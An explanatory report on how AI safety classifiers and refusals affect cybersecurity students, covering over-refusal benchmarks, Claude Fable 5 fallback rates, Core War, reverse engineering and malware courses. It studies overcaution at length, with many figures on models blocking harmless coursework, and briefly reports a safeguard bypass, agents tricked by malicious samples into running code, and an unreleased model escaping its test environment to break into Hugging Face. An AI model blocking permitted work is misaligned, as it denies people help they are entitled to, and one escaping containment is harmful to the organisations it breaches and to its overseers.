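Earlier measurements used prompts written for testing. According to Campbell and colleagues, CyberSecEval 2 measured a "false refusal rate" on synthetic challenges in the style of capture the flag. OR-Bench (2024) measured only over-refusal, while FORTRESS (2025) also measured successful attempts to get past safeguards. Jones and colleagues think researchers have since largely replaced over-refusal benchmarks with tests of whether agents carry out harmful tasks.

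Prompts written for a test are less realistic than questions from students under attack, but they allow fair comparisons between models. *RefusalBench* (2026), a biology benchmark, gave different models identical prompts at several levels of risk. The models refused between 0.6% and 94.9% of the prompts, and an average of 20% of the harmless ones. Clear refusals made up 30.2% of all responses, or 47.3% with partial answers included. The competition study combines these categories into a single figure, which would hide that difference.

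The competition study's biggest limitation today is the age of its models. Its detector counted only refusals in the text of the models' replies, so its results do not measure how often the separate classifiers and account checks of 2026 block a student.

The closest recent equivalent is a test in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*. The company gave five 2026 models capture-the-flag-style security tasks, with each developer's standard safeguards switched on. Four of the models refused none of the harmless tasks, and GPT-5.5 refused 1.1%. The models complied with between 6.9% and 35.7% of the requests that the company thought a model should refuse.

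The two tests count different things, so those numbers can't be compared directly with 12.2%, though they look far better. SpaceXAI put dual-use requests in the group that models should refuse, so its test could count refusing a student's request for a working exploit as correct, where Campbell and colleagues would have called it a mistake. SpaceXAI also wrote the tasks and was grading its own model against competitors.

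An internal OpenAI measure covers only advanced requests, such as chaining exploits and bypassing logins. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 2% of them even with Daybreak Blue, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95%. In SpaceXAI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol refused no harmless tasks. The model could therefore refuse a student working on a hard exploitation puzzle far more often than one who wants help reading logs.

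Newer models don't always refuse less. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused more legitimate requests than Sonnet 4.6 on security-related tests in its programming tool, but refused malicious ones much more reliably. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests in Anthropic's tests, up from 0.13% for Opus 4.1, and cybersecurity was one of the main areas affected, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on the release. The 0.23% rate is about a fiftieth of the competition figure, but those tests covered many kinds of sensitive topics, whereas every request in the competition came from someone defending a network.

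Jones and colleagues found much higher refusal rates when they built 20 simple practice websites, each with a known flaw, and displayed them under the web addresses of real organisations in government, health care, power and transport. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex always refused to attack the sites, while Claude Opus 4.5 refused 85% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 13%. The sites were harmless, but the address alone could make a request look like an attack on a hospital, for example, so refusing was understandable. Jones and colleagues criticise the models for relying on the address without checking the site itself. In a more realistic setting, where the researchers wanted the models to refuse, six of the eight did so no more than 5% of the time.

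## Refusals observed in models on release

Most of the public evidence about classifier blocks concerns Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. At launch, Anthropic warned that the model's safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, and said the safeguards triggered "on average, in less than 5% of sessions". In those sessions, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. The figure counts all sessions in which the safeguards triggered, not just those in which they caught a harmless request.

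### What "less than 5% of sessions" measures

The Hacker News, a security news site, pointed out that Anthropic's count includes every fallback, including justified ones. The count is therefore an upper limit on the total disruption, not a measure of mistakes. It also combines fallbacks from all the subjects the classifiers covered at launch: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model.

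The figure of under 5% is an average across all sessions, so security students could be blocked far more often. If 1% of sessions involve security work, the classifiers could interrupt every one of them and add only one percentage point to the overall rate.

The rate of blocks also depends on whether it is counted per request or per session. The blogger cozypet noted in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a chat session may be one question, while an agent's session can run for hours and include hundreds of tool calls. If each request had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blocked, a student asking five questions would have a 0.5% chance of at least one block, and an agent making 200 calls would have an 18% chance.

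### Launch complaints and the suspension

Security researchers started complaining almost immediately. In TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026), the security veteran Matt Suiche said that Fable treated a request for secure code as security work and routed it to the weaker model. He thought the classifiers relied on keywords. The article also quotes a researcher on X who said that "even asking for a code review" triggered the classifiers, and it includes a similar complaint about reading a blog. If these accounts are right, at least the block on secure coding was a mistake under Anthropic's own rules, which class that work as benign.

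Users in other fields had the same trouble. The Decoder quoted a medical physicist who could not use Fable because the word "nuclear" comes up so often in the job, and mentioned that the filters had flagged another user's basic security review. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) collected more cases. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported on a letter in which security leaders recalled that the guardrails had been a "source of humor" among security people on launch day.

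All of this is good evidence that ordinary requests were blocked, but we can't use it to estimate how often, because people post about the requests that failed rather than the many that worked.

Fable 5 then stayed public for only three days. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on it, which obliged Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The order followed a report of the June bypass, which Amazon researchers had found. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, told Stokel-Walker that the administration's real goal was to stop everyone, including Americans, from using the model (*US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, 2026).

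In its statement on the suspension, Anthropic cited user complaints in its defence, saying that the safeguards were so strong that many users called them "overly broad". Such complaints are weak evidence of strength, because a classifier can block many harmless requests and still miss a clever attack.

Shortly before the suspension, Anthropic promised to make its cyber classifier flag fewer harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the stricter classifier, which Anthropic said flagged harmless coding and debugging more often. The June complaints are therefore about a system that Anthropic soon replaced, and a student who came back in July probably had more code requests blocked than before.

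The episode also gave developers a commercial reason to overblock. One borderline bypass took Anthropic's best public model off the market for nearly three weeks, while complaints about code review have not had a comparable effect.

### Counts by outside testers

Several organisations that rank AI models tried to test Fable 5 before it disappeared. Most used the API, where fallback is off by default. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, gathered their results, and Machine Heart's *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First* described another case, the coding benchmark ProgramBench. The table shows figures from both articles alongside Anthropic's own count.

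| Who or what | Unit counted | Share blocked or passed to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sessions, all subjects | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in a general index of ten tests | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for agents | About 35% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |
| ProgramBench | Programming tasks | 100% (200 of 200) |

The rates differ so much mainly because the tasks differ. Artificial Analysis used a broad mix of tasks, and most of its fallbacks were on science questions. Vals AI's figure covers only two subjects, both of which the classifiers were built to monitor. It is the most relevant figure for a security student, but it combines the two subjects and doesn't separate conceptual questions from requests to attack something.

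ProgramBench is unusual because all 200 of its tasks were blocked. A classifier making scattered mistakes would have let some through, so the trigger was probably something they all shared, such as the format or the instructions. Similarly, if a teacher gives every exercise in a problem set the same introduction and it mentions hacking, that introduction might cause the whole set to be blocked.

### Textbook questions and hands-on tasks

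*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small probe from June 2026 by an unnamed author, comes closest to testing how models handle study questions. It used the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The author put each question to Fable 5 in a fresh session, with an instruction to reply with only the letter of the right answer, then repeated the exercise with Opus 4.8 as a control.

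Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43 of the 120 questions, and Opus 4.8 answered them all. The blocks fell very unevenly:

| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

One of the blocked biology questions was about natural selection in giraffes.

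The security result counts against Suiche's guess about keywords, since fifteen exam questions on computer security would almost certainly use the subject's vocabulary. The author suggests that the cyber classifier either reacts to code and operations instead of concepts, or is much better calibrated than the biology one. The first explanation fits the other evidence better, because security researchers' complaints were largely about code, and in Anthropic's own tests the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive tasks. It also fits the written policy, which lists textbook discussion as a benign use. If this explanation is right, a student could ask Fable 5 how a type of flaw arises and get an answer, then paste in a practice program and be blocked.

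Fifteen questions are too few to establish that textbook questions are safe from blocks. If the classifier blocked 10% of them, a sample of 15 would contain no blocks about one time in five, and at 18% this would still happen about one time in twenty. The contrast with biology is much more certain, because the same underlying rate would almost never produce 0 of 15 in one subject and 15 of 15 in the other by chance.

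The questions were also very mild, since a one-letter answer is of no use to an attacker. Real students ask follow-up questions, want explanations and attach files. Fable 5 went offline on 12 June, so a June probe must have tested the launch classifier rather than the stricter one introduced in July.

### From Opus 5 to GPT-6 Astra

Later that summer Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 with lighter safeguards. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the company estimated that the model's cyber classifiers would intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. It justified the difference by saying that Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but remained far behind at exploiting them.

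Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Anthropic promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions. Security seems to have lagged behind. According to Anthropic's current help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the company charges for some requests that it blocks before the model answers. It charges for blocked requests involving biology, copying attempts and the development of advanced AI models, because its false-positive rates were lowest in those areas as of September 2026. It doesn't charge for blocked security requests. By Anthropic's ranking, its security blocks were therefore wrong more often than its biology blocks, the reverse of what the June probe found.

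According to Pogorelec, security blocks fell 60% from Fable 5.1 to 5.2, while biology blocks fell about 40%, so security may have caught up somewhat. But the effect on a class depends on how often Fable 5.1 blocked students' requests. A 60% cut would leave one request in five blocked if the starting rate was half, but one in fifty if it was one in twenty. The help page, which also covers Fable 5.2, still tells users to expect "high fallback rates" on routine security tasks, which sounds more like the higher starting rate.

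There is less public evidence on Opus 5.5. Pogorelec reports that, with its safeguards disabled, the model rediscovered 81.3% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities, compared with 89.6% for Mythos 5.2. This capability gives Anthropic a reason to keep the safeguards strict, but the score doesn't measure how often they block legitimate work.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the same week as Fable 5.1 and warned in advance that its safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for cyber misuse or for unauthorised behaviour by the model itself. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, users of ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, may get a chance to review a flagged action, but a task flagged through the API stops. A student working in ChatGPT could therefore continue a task that would stop in a study tool the university had built through the API.

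OpenAI's warning did not estimate how many legitimate tasks would stop. The very low completion rates in its system card don't provide that estimate either, because they come from exploit and red-teaming tasks that the standard safeguards are supposed to block.

### Few reports from students and teachers

The people quoted in the launch coverage are professional security researchers, scientists and software developers. Dated first-hand accounts from students, teachers or capture-the-flag players are very hard to find. The best record of what students encountered still comes from the defence competition, which involved three models from 2024.

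Students may still have had trouble that went unreported. Fable 5 was first available for three days in June, when many universities had finished teaching, and Anthropic included it in paid plans, which fewer students have. Reporters also tend to call people they already know in the industry. A student who gets a refusal on a homework exercise may well assume that the request was improper, or try another model.

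The companies are better placed to count refusals. Anthropic keeps all Fable traffic for 30 days, partly to find false positives, and invites users to report wrongful blocks. However, neither its session count nor its later percentages separate coursework from other security work. Separating them would be difficult because a student's request for an exploit looks much like anyone else's, but Anthropic could start with a sample of accounts held by universities.

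### What a fallback answer is worth

A block does little harm to a learner if the weaker model answers just as well. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.2% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and at 55.6% when each refusal counted as a failure. Opus 4.8's correct answers therefore added 37.6 percentage points. Fable 5 can have refused at most 44.4% of the questions, so Opus 4.8 got at least about 85% of the refused ones right.

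Performance dropped more on longer tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone and 17.6% of those in which Opus 4.8 took over. Some of this gap may be because the diverted tasks were harder. The combined pass rate of 22.0% implies that about 15% of tasks were diverted, but the reported share is 35%, so the figures may cover different sets of tasks.

Neither test covers security, where the fallback model, Opus 4.8, has its own blocks. CyberScoop's *Anthropic's new model is Mythos on a leash*, citing Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8, reports that the model could reproduce nearly 80% of known vulnerabilities in real open-source projects from a general description without safeguards, but only 1% with them. Opus 4.8 is easily good enough to tutor a beginner, and it answered all 15 computer security questions in the June probe. But a student who needs a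 working exploit for a practice program will probably get a second refusal from it.

Fallback also doesn't always happen. In the June probe, which ran Fable 5 from a script through Anthropic's programming tool, blocked questions produced an error message that the request appeared to violate the usage policy. A student who asks about giraffes and gets that message might reasonably worry about their account.

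### Why the developers accept the cost

Anthropic's main reason was to release the model sooner. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product head, told Axios (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026) that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and expected fallbacks on harmless requests to become less frequent. She also told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic wanted to make the model generally available, safely, as soon as it could. For biology, Anthropic wrote that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

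The safety margin also limits the damage from bypasses. Many bypasses unlock only a small part of what the classifier blocks, and Anthropic argues that a minor one lets through only requests in the margin, which are mostly harmless. The Amazon case roughly fit this pattern.

At launch, Anthropic had planned to restrict help with building advanced AI models without telling the affected users. It dropped the plan within two days after an angry reaction. Its explanation, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, was that people can probe a safeguard they can see, so a visible one has to be broader and will make more mistakes. By that reasoning, the notice telling a student that a weaker model has answered is one cause of collateral refusals. The notice still seems worth having, because students need to know which model answered to judge the answer.

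OpenAI gave more weight to attackers when it limited Astra, and accepted that the limits would prevent some legitimate defensive work. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that the model would help defenders find and fix serious weaknesses, but could make attackers more effective if it were released without safeguards.

Mowshowitz thinks users should mostly accept the fallback to Opus. In his view, Anthropic was never going to release the unrestricted model to everyone, so the realistic alternative to getting Opus 5% of the time was getting it all the time. That argument is persuasive for most people. But nearly all of an exploitation student's requests may fall back, so for that student it shows only that Fable 5's launch didn't make things worse. The argument has also weakened since June, because Fable 5.2 still sends security requests to Opus 4.8, while students of most other subjects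 now get answers from a much newer model.

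## Core War, reverse engineering classes and malware analysis courses

Most public complaints about blocked requests come from professionals, so they don't show which course exercises are likely to be blocked. The exercises themselves give some indication. Core War, reverse engineering and malware analysis all involve low-level code, which is close to the instructions a processor carries out, and all use words that also appear in the companies' lists of banned activities. But a Core War program does nothing outside its game, while a malware sample can damage real computers.

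### How Core War works

A. K. Dewdney introduced Core War to the public in *Scientific American* in 1984. Coding Horror's *Core War*, a blog post that quotes Dewdney at length, explains the original rules. The game takes place in a simulated memory, called the core, with 8,000 numbered cells that each hold one instruction. The core is circular, so the first cell follows the last. Players write programs, called warriors, in Redcode, a small language invented for the game. The larger of Redcode's two standard versions has 19 instructions, including ones that copy data, do arithmetic, compare values and jump to another cell.

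A battle between two warriors runs as follows:

1. The simulator places both warriors at random positions in the core. Neither contains any information about where the other is.
2. The simulator carries out one instruction from one warrior, then one from the other, and keeps alternating.
3. Each warrior tries to overwrite the other's cells with instructions that the simulator can't carry out.
4. A warrior that runs into such an instruction loses. In later versions, a warrior can run many processes at once, and loses only when all of them have stopped.
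5. If both are still running when time is up, they may tie.

Core War players call three broad strategies rock, paper and scissors. A rock warrior scatters bad instructions around the core, a paper warrior fills it with copies of itself, and a scissors warrior searches for its opponent before attacking.

Warriors run only inside the simulator, which steps through them as data, because no real processor executes Redcode. No Redcode instruction opens a file, uses a network or calls the operating system. A warrior also can't address anything outside the game, because the core is circular and even a very large address wraps around to one of its 8,000 cells.

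### Digital Red Queen

In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues at MIT and Sakana AI, a Japanese AI company, had a language model write Core War warriors and improve them over many generations. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025, after early trials showed no significant gain from larger models.

The procedure starts with a single warrior. In each round, the researchers evolve a new warrior to beat all the earlier ones, then add the winner to the opponents for the next round. The name refers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

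Within a round, a grid sorts warriors by how many processes they start and how much of the core they touch, and each square keeps only the best warrior of its type. The software repeatedly picks a warrior from the grid, prompts the model to improve it, tests the new version in the simulator and keeps it if it beats the warrior already in its square. The grid preserves a variety of approaches, and the results got worse when the researchers removed it.

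The scoring rewards warriors for surviving and for eliminating opponents. A battle between *N* warriors has *N* points, divided evenly among its time steps, and the surviving warriors share the points at each step. If two warriors both last to the end, each gets 1 point. If one eliminates the other halfway through, it gets 1.5 points and the loser gets 0.5.

In their first experiment, the researchers ran a separate search against each of 294 warriors written by people:

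| What faced the human warriors | Result |
|---|---|
| One warrior written by the model in a single attempt | Beat 1.7% on average |
| Eight attempts, counted together | Beat 22.1% |
| All the evolved warriors, counted together | Beat 89.1%, beat or tied 96.3% |
| One evolved warrior | Beat or tied 27.9% on average |

The 96.3% figure counts a success for the whole collection whenever any one member succeeds. A typical evolved warrior did poorly against opponents it had not trained against. Running many rounds helped, and across 96 such runs the warriors gradually did better against 317 human-written opponents. They also came to behave more alike, although their code stayed just as varied. One of the better warriors beat 80% of the human-written ones.

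Kumar and colleagues never mention a refusal. Their first experiment ran 294 searches of 1,000 steps each, so at one request per step the model received roughly 294,000 requests for programs meant to crash other programs. The researchers would probably have noticed if it had refused a large share of these, but they could easily have missed a small share, because a refusal contains no valid program and the search would have moved on to the next attempt. Their instructions also told the model that it was a coding assistant for the Core War game, which a student might not think to do. The model, GPT-4.1 mini, is also older than the strict cyber safeguards of 2026. The experiment shows that a language model can play Core War at length, but it's weak evidence about what happens when a student asks Claude Fable or GPT-6 Astra for help. The researchers have published their prompts, so anyone could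 run them on a current model and count the refusals.

### Worms in the game and worms in the policies

Core War's vocabulary sounds alarming. Sakana AI's summary of its *Digital Red Queen* research describes the game's competing programs, called warriors, as using "targeted self-replication, data bombing, and massive multithreading" to crash one another. Anthropic's ban on developing malware covers worms, which also replicate themselves, spreading from one computer to another.

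Core War's overlap with malware goes back to its origins. Dewdney wrote that the game was inspired by a story about Creeper, a program that copied itself from machine to machine in a company's network until it crowded out useful work. In the story, someone then wrote another self-copying program, Reaper, which destroyed every copy of Creeper and finally itself. Dewdney thought the story had grown out of two real programs, a game called Darwin from Bell Laboratories and a program called Worm from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto.

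However, a Core War replicator resembles a worm only in the words used to describe it. A worm has to reach another computer over a network and start running there, usually through a software flaw or by tricking someone. A replicator only copies a few instructions from one cell to another in a simulator that the players started themselves. Rewriting it for a real processor would produce a program that copies a block of memory, which ordinary software does all the time. Help with a warrior therefore gives an attacker practically no uplift.

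Kumar and colleagues suggest that the search method could also be used to discover real exploits and defences. If a student asked for help adapting it to attack real software, a developer could reasonably refuse that request while still helping with the game.

The claim that the game is harmless needs a slight qualification. Some of the model's warriors produced extremely large numbers, which can presumably slow down or crash ordinary software, so the researchers had to modify the simulator. Such numbers are a nuisance for whoever runs the simulator, but they don't give a warrior any access to the underlying computer.

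### Whether models refuse to help with it

There appears to be no public report of an AI model refusing to help with Core War, but the game has few players, so refusals may have gone unreported. Evidence from related fields is mixed.

The closest case involves a hobby compiler, a program that translates source code into processor instructions. In *Compilers and AI 'cyber' defense*, the programmer Steve Klabnik, who does no security work, reports that OpenAI's Sol stopped partway through work on the compiler with a notice about cybersecurity requests, and that the same happened with Fable. When asked about the block, Sol pointed to the project's tests, some of which deliberately crash a program to check that the compiler handles errors properly. A model generally can't see why a separate safeguard was triggered, so this explanation is a guess, though a reasonable one. Core War code seems at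 least as likely to cause such a block, since the aim of the game is to crash another program.

Wording alone might also trigger a block. Mike Loukides, who compiles a monthly list of technology trends for the publisher O'Reilly, had been using Claude to summarise the day's technology news for a couple of months when the safeguards on Claude Sonnet 5 blocked the task. Claude attributed the block to a mention of vulnerabilities and exploits in the description of one of the news sites. If that is right, a request about bombers and replicators could be blocked for the same reason. However, the computer security questions in the June 2026 probe triggered no blocks on Fable 5.

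An AI reviewer that sees the context can evidently recognise the game. ClawHub's *ModelWar* (2026), a catalogue page for an add-on that lets AI agents play Core War, includes an automated security review by GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, which rated the add-on benign with medium confidence. The review checked whether the add-on was safe to install, not whether a user was asking for something dangerous, so it's only indirect evidence about safety classifiers. But the AI model in the second stage of Anthropic's classifiers might well recognise a game too.

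The worry that safeguards catch Core War players is therefore plausible, but nobody has measured how often it happens.

### What students do in a reverse engineering class

Reverse engineering classes use programs for real processors, often small ones that a teacher wrote and compiled. Compiling usually discards the names and comments that made the source code readable, and the student has to recover their meaning. Radey, West and Fawaz (2026), in *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems*, distinguish static analysis, which examines a program without running it, from dynamic analysis, which observes it as it runs. Students commonly practise both through exercises like these:

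- Explaining a function: a tool called a decompiler turns compiled code into something closer to source code, and the student describes what one part of it does.
- Restoring names: the student gives functions and variables meaningful labels, which makes the rest of the program easier to follow.
- Recognising standard parts: the student works out that a stretch of code is, for example, a well-known encryption method.
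- Following the program as it runs: a debugger pauses it at chosen points so that the student can inspect its memory.
- Finding a hidden value: the program contains a flag or accepts only one password, and the student recovers it.
- Finding a flaw: the student looks for a mistake that an attacker could use.

Of these exercises, only the search for a flaw clearly falls under one of Anthropic's blocks on Fable. It is less clear whether password recovery does, because a classifier might classify it as an attempt to bypass a login.

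Reverse engineering is slow even for small programs. *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2019) cites an earlier experiment in which participants needed 39 minutes on average to answer common malware questions about snippets of fewer than 150 lines. This makes AI assistance attractive, and two related studies have measured how much it helps.

### A controlled study of novices and experts

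*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 self-described novices and 24 self-described experts, including students who had taken malware courses. Each participant analysed two compiled programs built like capture-the-flag puzzles: a server with its own communication protocol and a file manager that encrypts its files. Each program had 26 functions and 400 to 500 lines of source code.

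Each participant had AI help with one of the two programs, chosen at random, and worked on the other without it. The help came from 2024-era models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, through a chat box and buttons in the decompiler. The buttons could summarise a function, suggest names or look for vulnerabilities. Participants could read the code but not run it. They then explained in writing how to obtain the flag, and two researchers scored each answer from 0 to 8. Seven points were for understanding specific things, and the eighth was for a fully correct solution.

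The main measure was the score divided by the minutes spent. Novices averaged 0.04 points per minute without AI and 0.07 with it, an improvement of about 98% when calculated from the unrounded figures. Experts barely improved. The difference between novices with AI and experts was not statistically significant, but with 24 people in each group, that doesn't prove they performed equally well. The measure also combines understanding and speed, so the novices may have finished sooner without understanding any more.

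The paper gives a second figure, 0.06, for novices working without AI, which would reduce the improvement to about a sixth. That figure probably covers all their sessions, with and without AI, because the scores next to it match the averages for all sessions.

AI helped with some parts of the work and hurt others:

- Experts with AI understood functions containing common algorithms about two and a half times as fast, but were much slower on two functions with custom code.
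- Participants who named more functions and variables themselves tended to understand the program better. Names supplied by the AI showed no such relationship.
- Nine of the ten best performers with AI asked all their questions about a function on their first visit to it, and did the later work themselves.
- Participants who asked the AI to find vulnerabilities more often tended to score lower. Three of them reported a flaw that did not exist after the AI had suggested it.

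These findings are mostly correlations. Participants who were already struggling may have been more likely to press the vulnerability button, for instance. Naming things might improve understanding, as the researchers suspect, but people who understand a program also find it easier to name its parts.

The participants used the AI 1,517 times, and the paper discusses wrong, vague and distracting answers but not refusals. Yet GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also took part in the defence competition study, where about one request in eight met a refusal. The requests may explain the difference. Most of the buttons sent one function's code with a neutral instruction, such as summarising or renaming, and participants used the vulnerability button only 34 times. The researchers did not count refusals, so a few may have gone unrecorded.

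### AI models working alone on the same programs

In a follow-up, *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave the same two programs to nine AI models working without human help. Each model tried each program five times and, like the people, could read the code but not run it. Another AI model graded the answers on the seven specific points. In a sample of 200, its grades agreed with those of human checkers 94.5% of the time.

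| Who analysed the programs | Server, out of 7 | File manager, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten people | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 people | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Bottom ten people | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 2.0 |

GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 (which anyone can download) were statistically no more than one point worse than the top ten people on either program. The models averaged about 11 minutes per program, while those people took 75 minutes on the server and 47 on the file manager.

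The comparison has some weaknesses. The programs and their source code were public before some of the models finished training, so their training data may have included them. The researchers also ranked people by points per minute, so the top ten were not necessarily the highest scorers. Both programs are also small and undisguised. When Doria and colleagues checked 4,000 real programs, between 2% and 39% of them, depending on the type, had decompiled code too long for even the largest models to process at once.

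The models jumped around the program, read most functions once and never used the renaming tools, while the people kept revisiting functions. A student who gets a finished analysis from a model therefore misses the naming and rereading that make up much of the exercise.

Doria and colleagues report no refusals, and they found that the leading companies' models made serious attempts at the task even when they did badly. Fable passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so Opus 4.8's scores help show what a student loses when a request is blocked. About five of the seven points on each program were for explaining what it does, and two were for identifying its flaws. Opus 4.8 averaged at least six on both programs, so it must have found flaws as well as explained the code. If the researchers had only ordinary access, which they don't specify, Opus 4.8 could handle a whole class exercise of this size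 as well as the best people in the study.

That doesn't mean it would write the exploit. The task asked for an explanation in words, and Opus 4.8 reproduces very few known vulnerabilities with its safeguards on. Newer Claude models could also be stricter about this exercise, given the block on finding flaws in compiled programs. In 2024, AI was so unreliable at finding vulnerabilities that a student lost little without its help. The best models have since become good at it, so a student now loses more when that help is blocked.

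### Four steps in a malware course

A malware course applies the same skills to programs that someone wrote to do harm. Analysts usually run such samples in a virtual machine that they can discard afterwards. The work has several steps, and the companies' policies treat them differently:

| Step | What the student ends up with | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a sample | A description of what it does | Benign in the mid-2026 list, but classifiers may interrupt it | Daybreak Blue |
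| Removing its disguise | A readable version of the same program | Not named; nearest is malware reverse engineering | Not named; nearest is malware analysis under Blue |
| Writing detection rules | A pattern that identifies the malware | Listed under Defense Access | Blue (detecting attacks) |
| Altering the sample | A changed malicious program | Prohibited | No entry |

Reading a malware sample means finding out what it does to a computer, what it looks for and what it contacts. The resulting report is useful to defenders and hard to use in an attack, but models still refuse some of this work. In the student defence competition, 34.3% of malware analysis requests counted as refused. AppSec Santa (2026), a security blog, describes a more recent case in which Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, refused to help read the installation script of a malicious software package. The script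 belonged to a worm that was targeting Claude Code users. The refusal linked to Anthropic's usage policy and verification programme. The blogger reconstructed the request from memory, so its exact wording is uncertain, but explaining what such a script steals and where it sends the data is normal analysis.

Anthropic's October help page on verification warns unverified users that malware analysis "may be interrupted by our safety classifiers". This helps reconcile the company's two documents on the subject. Anthropic apparently doesn't forbid this work to ordinary users, but its classifiers can't reliably distinguish it from work the company forbids. If a student is blocked from reading a malware sample, the block is probably a mistake, and Anthropic expects such mistakes to continue.

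If the malware's makers have obfuscated it, meaning they rewrote it to behave the same but be much harder to read, the next step is to make it readable again (deobfuscation). Legitimate companies also obfuscate software to protect their products from copying. Neither AI company's rules mention deobfuscation by name. It is part of reverse engineering, but the result is more sensitive than a written report because it can be a cleaner version of working malware. A classifier might also mistake a request to deobfuscate malware for a request to hide it from antivirus software, which Anthropic prohibits, because both involve the same tricks.

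A poor answer at this step may be due to obfuscation rather than a refusal. Radey and colleagues cite research in which two common forms of obfuscation each reduced an AI decompiler's success by more than 70%. Many studies, including the two comparisons of humans and AI above, avoid obfuscated programs, so their results probably overstate how well AI would do on a typical malware sample.

Detection rules are the most clearly defensive part of the course. A student writes a rule describing features that the malware has and harmless programs lack, then tests it on both. An attacker could use a published rule to learn what to change, but defenders routinely share such rules. The attached malware sample is more likely to cause a problem, because Anthropic's classifiers also scan it.

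The written rules are strictest about altering malware samples, but a course can have good reasons to do it. For example, students may need to change a sample slightly to test whether their detection rule still works. Criminals do almost exactly the same thing to get past antivirus software. The difference is what happens to the file afterwards, which an AI model can't observe. A refusal is easier to defend at this step than at the other three.

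Developers also have reason to be cautious when users aren't criminals. Radey and colleagues found that AI agents built for reverse engineering commonly let the model run any command. They argue that someone could design a malicious program to trick such an agent into running harmful code on its host computer. A student who lets an agent analyse a sample outside a virtual machine could infect a laptop that way. Keeping the agent inside the virtual machine and restricting its commands would address the risk more directly than blocking the student's question.

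### Cisco Talos on refusals during real attacks

Professional defenders do similar work under more pressure. In the second half of 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, published an opinion essay about the "safety penalty", its term for the time defenders lose when a model's safeguards block legitimate work, such as deobfuscating a malware sample or explaining a working exploit. The analyst then has to do the job by hand.

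According to Talos, in July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model being tested without its usual safeguards escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face tried to investigate with its usual cloud model, but that model refused the forensic request. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model with fewer restrictions, and Talos says this delayed the response.

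Talos doesn't say which model refused, what Hugging Face asked it or how long the delay lasted. It urges security teams to measure how often models refuse their requests, but its essay includes no survey, test or refusal rate. The essay therefore shows that a refusal can interrupt a real investigation, but not how often this happens or how much damage it causes.

Talos argues more broadly that attackers avoid the penalty by using downloadable models, which it believes have nearly caught up with the best restricted ones. The results from Doria and colleagues partly support this. Kimi K3 did as well as GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, but the other downloadable models did much worse, at least when they had to navigate the programs on their own. Defenders and universities can use the same downloadable models, so a refusal from one company slows and inconveniences them but doesn't leave them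 without help.

Talos recommends that organisations run or rent models whose limits they control, or at least keep one in reserve. Its parent company, Cisco, sells security products and data-centre equipment and could profit if more companies did this, which the essay doesn't mention. The advice may still be sound for a company that has to respond to attacks at any hour. The argument about lost time applies less to a malware course, where a blocked question might delay a student by an evening but doesn't give an intruder longer inside a network.

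## What AI help adds to an attacker's ability

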